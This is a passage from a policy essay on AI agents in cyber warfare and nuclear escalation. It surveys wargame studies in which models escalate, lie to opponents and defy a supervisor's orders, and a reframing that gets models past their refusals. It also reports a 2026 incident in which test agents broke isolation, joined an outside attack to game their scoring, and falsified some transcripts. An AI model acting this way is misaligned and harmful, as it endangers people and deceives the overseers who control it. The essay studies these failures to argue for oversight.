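At the last step, software carries out the attack. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) examined how AI might change each of 66 arguments about cyber conflict. Lohn found no single answer to whether AI favours attack or defence, but identified several escalation risks. More attacks make it more likely that one crosses a threshold by accident. Commanders may hand decisions to AI because it is fast, even if it isn't reliable. AI may also be bad at predicting how people will react, especially if its training data comes mostly from the attacker's own culture. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, but there is no record of how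 nuclear powers react to losing a command network in a crisis, so models can't be trained on one.

More operations can raise the total risk even if each is safer. Suppose a state's hackers carry out 20 operations a year, each with a 0.1% chance of grave escalation. The chance of at least one grave escalation in a year is about 2%. If AI agents make each operation five times safer but allow the state to carry out 400 a year, that chance rises to about 7.7%.

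The benefits add up too, so this alone is no reason to stop. With a possible loss of 10,000, each operation now has an expected loss of 2, well below the benefit of 15 in the earlier model. But the 400 will include many operations that A would never have spent a skilled team on. If an operation is worth only 1 to A, A should not run it at an expected loss of 2, however easy it is to launch. Because a shortage of hackers no longer rules out such operations, A needs a policy that does.

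The calculation also treats the operations as independent, but agents built on the same model may all make the same mistake, such as taking a nuclear network for an ordinary one. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) warns that errors which are acceptable in isolation can compound when many agents interact.

AI could also reduce some risks. Lohn points out that a state that can break into networks quickly has less reason to enter them in advance, or to use its access before losing it. Investigators might also learn more about the purpose of a captured AI agent than about that of ordinary malware, because they could test when the agent would do damage. But the rival can't rely on the test if the state that deployed the agent can update it at any moment.

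Agents that need no instructions from home are especially useful against networks with no outside connection, which include some of the most sensitive military ones. A also has least control there, because it can't correct the agent or call it back once it is inside. The agent may also have to run on whatever computers it finds there, and so be less capable than the version A tested.

### Language models in simulated crises

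Researchers have studied AI advice mostly with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, including Schneider, had five models make military and foreign policy decisions for invented nations in simulations involving cyberattacks and invasions. All five escalated at first, and most occasionally took violent or nuclear action, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). A 2025 study by Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models. Better reasoning did not solve the problem, and the simulations included nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

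Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers. In each turn, each side announced an intention, which could be a lie, and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. A model deliberately chose it once, and the other two cases came from a rule that sometimes replaced a move with a more extreme one to represent an accident. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession.

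| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 25% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 0% | 75% |

GPT-5.2 mostly held back in games without a deadline, and its opponents took advantage. The scoring explains much of this result, which makes it weaker evidence against unilateral restraint than it appears. The side that escalated further in a turn generally gained territory, and a side with enough territory won, even if both had used nuclear weapons. The scoring therefore rewards a state for improving its position relative to its rival and doesn't count the loss that both would suffer.

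The effect of deadlines is more worrying. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in all games with one. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the two effects, but a model that seems restrained when officials test it without time pressure may give less restrained advice in a crisis.

People also escalate in games. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) compared six models with groups of students in four simulations, including one about Taiwan. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second, when both students and models chose harsher actions. The models mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability and cooperation, so a peaceful-sounding explanation is weak evidence that a model's advice is restrained.

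A much larger study found far less nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%. Unlike the models in Payne's games, these had no opponent to beat or territory to win.

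The answers were also unstable. The researchers asked each question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24% of them, the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. An official who wants a forceful option may therefore get one just by asking again. The models also recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that some such differences may reflect real nuclear doctrines.

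The wording of a task can change whether a model answers. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refused when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game. Some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

These studies show that a government should test a model many times, under time pressure and in every language its staff will use, before relying on it. They can't establish how likely a government is to start a war on a model's advice, because Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, Payne's 21 games are a small sample, and developers have since released newer models.

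### Agents that went beyond their task

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to cheat. They joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

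Although this was not a military operation, a cyber command would also set its agents to hack something, as OpenAI did. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched did not join the attack. The 700 that did were sharing information and dividing up the work, so their mistakes were not independent. The calculation with 400 independent operations leaves out this kind of failure.

The case also suggests that slow human oversight can still be useful. The agents began communicating on 8 July and did not start the attack until 11 July, so a supervisor who had seen their messages would have had more than two days to stop them. But supervisors can't rely on the agents' own records, because METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined.

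Suppose one of A's agents strayed from the rival's supply network into its missile command. A could truthfully say that nobody had ordered this, but the rival would have little reason to believe it in a crisis. The same problem arose in Payne's games, where only the side that suffered an accident knew it was one.

### Rules a state can adopt alone

A state could require a person to approve every strike, but American policy doesn't go that far. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which Kahn and colleagues still cited in May 2026, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define which levels are appropriate, and it doesn't apply to cyber tools.

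Approval means little if the reviewer has no time to think. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets takes about 167 hours, or one long shift for twenty people. Reviewers can work on different targets at once, so the main burden of careful approval for A is staffing rather than delay. A should also tell reviewers how thoroughly it has tested the software. The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when told the adviser had been extensively tested.

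The rule that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons already has wide support. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed it in November 2024, and Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, as having said something similar. Nobody can easily verify these promises, but each state has its own reason to keep them, because a launch by its own faulty software would be a disaster for it.

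One argument for automation is that it makes threats more believable. Payne cites research suggesting that an enemy may take a nuclear threat more seriously if humans have less control over carrying it out. Some teams in Schneider's wargame planned to automate launches to make sure they could still retaliate. But such a system would also respond to a false alarm, and the state would have given up its chance to stop the launch.

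The statement by Biden and Xi covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. A president could keep complete control over that decision and still rely on warnings filtered by one AI and choose from options drafted by another, a language model. A stricter rule would bar language models from proposing nuclear options. Governments would lose little, since they already employ experts to draft these options and rarely need a new one within seconds.

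For cyber agents, instructions alone are not enough, because OpenAI's agents knowingly went beyond their tasks. A needs limits that the agents can't change:

- An official approves each network before an agent can reach it.
- Each agent stops after a fixed time unless an official renews its permission.
- No agent enters a network where A can't monitor it and shut it down.
- A separate team watches the agents and stores the records where they can't alter them.

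Under these rules, A would give up most autonomous attacks on isolated networks. It would keep much of the benefit of autonomy elsewhere, because an agent could still search for flaws or analyse stolen data without asking permission at every step.

International rules will take longer. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at UN meetings in Geneva for more than a decade, and the United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules. Kahn and colleagues quote a draft text from May 2025 that calls for states to take measures against automation bias. The talks grew out of a treaty on conventional weapons, so they may settle little about agents that attack only computer networks. If a state wants limits on such agents soon, it will probably have to adopt those limits alone.

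### Whether the faster side wins

The main objection to these rules is that a state that waits for human approval will lose to one that doesn't. Hammond and colleagues expect autonomous agents to have a competitive advantage over systems with humans in the loop. Whether this advantage matters in a conflict depends on the task.

Speed can decide the outcome when a missile is seconds from a ship. The Pentagon's directive allows for this by exempting some supervised systems that defend ships and bases from special review by senior officials. Speed also matters in defending networks, where software has to disconnect an infected computer before people could meet to discuss it. In 2017 hackers used a leaked flaw to launch the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, which Lohn cites as examples of how quickly attackers can already do damage.

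These uses are mostly defensive, and an AI that makes a mistake while defending a network usually harms its own side. The harm may still be serious, because attackers might trick the AI into shutting down the systems it protects. But if A disconnects its own computers, its rival is unlikely to fear for its nuclear deterrent. Shooting at aircraft is more dangerous, as the 1988 airliner case shows, so even a fast air-defence system needs limits on where and when it can fire by itself.

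Attacks on moving targets are a harder case. Suppose it takes 20 hours to find and approve a target by hand, and AI cuts this to 12 minutes. If A adds a ten-minute human review, the total is 22 minutes, still more than 50 times as fast as before. A rival that skips the review will sometimes hit a missile launcher that would have driven away during A's review. The extra ten minutes make almost no difference against a bridge or an airfield. The American campaign against Iran suggests that a state can gain most of the speed while people still make the decisions, because Maven's reported advantage was bringing information to commanders sooner.

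Waiting for review is even less of a disadvantage in most offensive cyber operations, because they take so long to prepare. Lohn notes that a campaign stays slow if any essential part of it does. One explanation for Russia's limited cyberattacks during its 2022 invasion of Ukraine is that its hackers had too little time to prepare. That is a reason to start preparing earlier or use AI to prepare faster, but skipping an hour of review at the end would hardly have helped.

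A government whose nuclear missiles can survive an attack has time to check whether a warning is real. One that expects to lose its missiles within minutes may want software that responds faster, but protecting the missiles better would give it more time without adding the risk of an automatic launch.

In the crisis, A's hackers have already been inside the rival's network for months. If A's leaders take an hour to decide whether to disrupt it, they risk losing some surprise. An AI agent with permission to act alone might shut the network down before anyone asks whether it carries nuclear orders.
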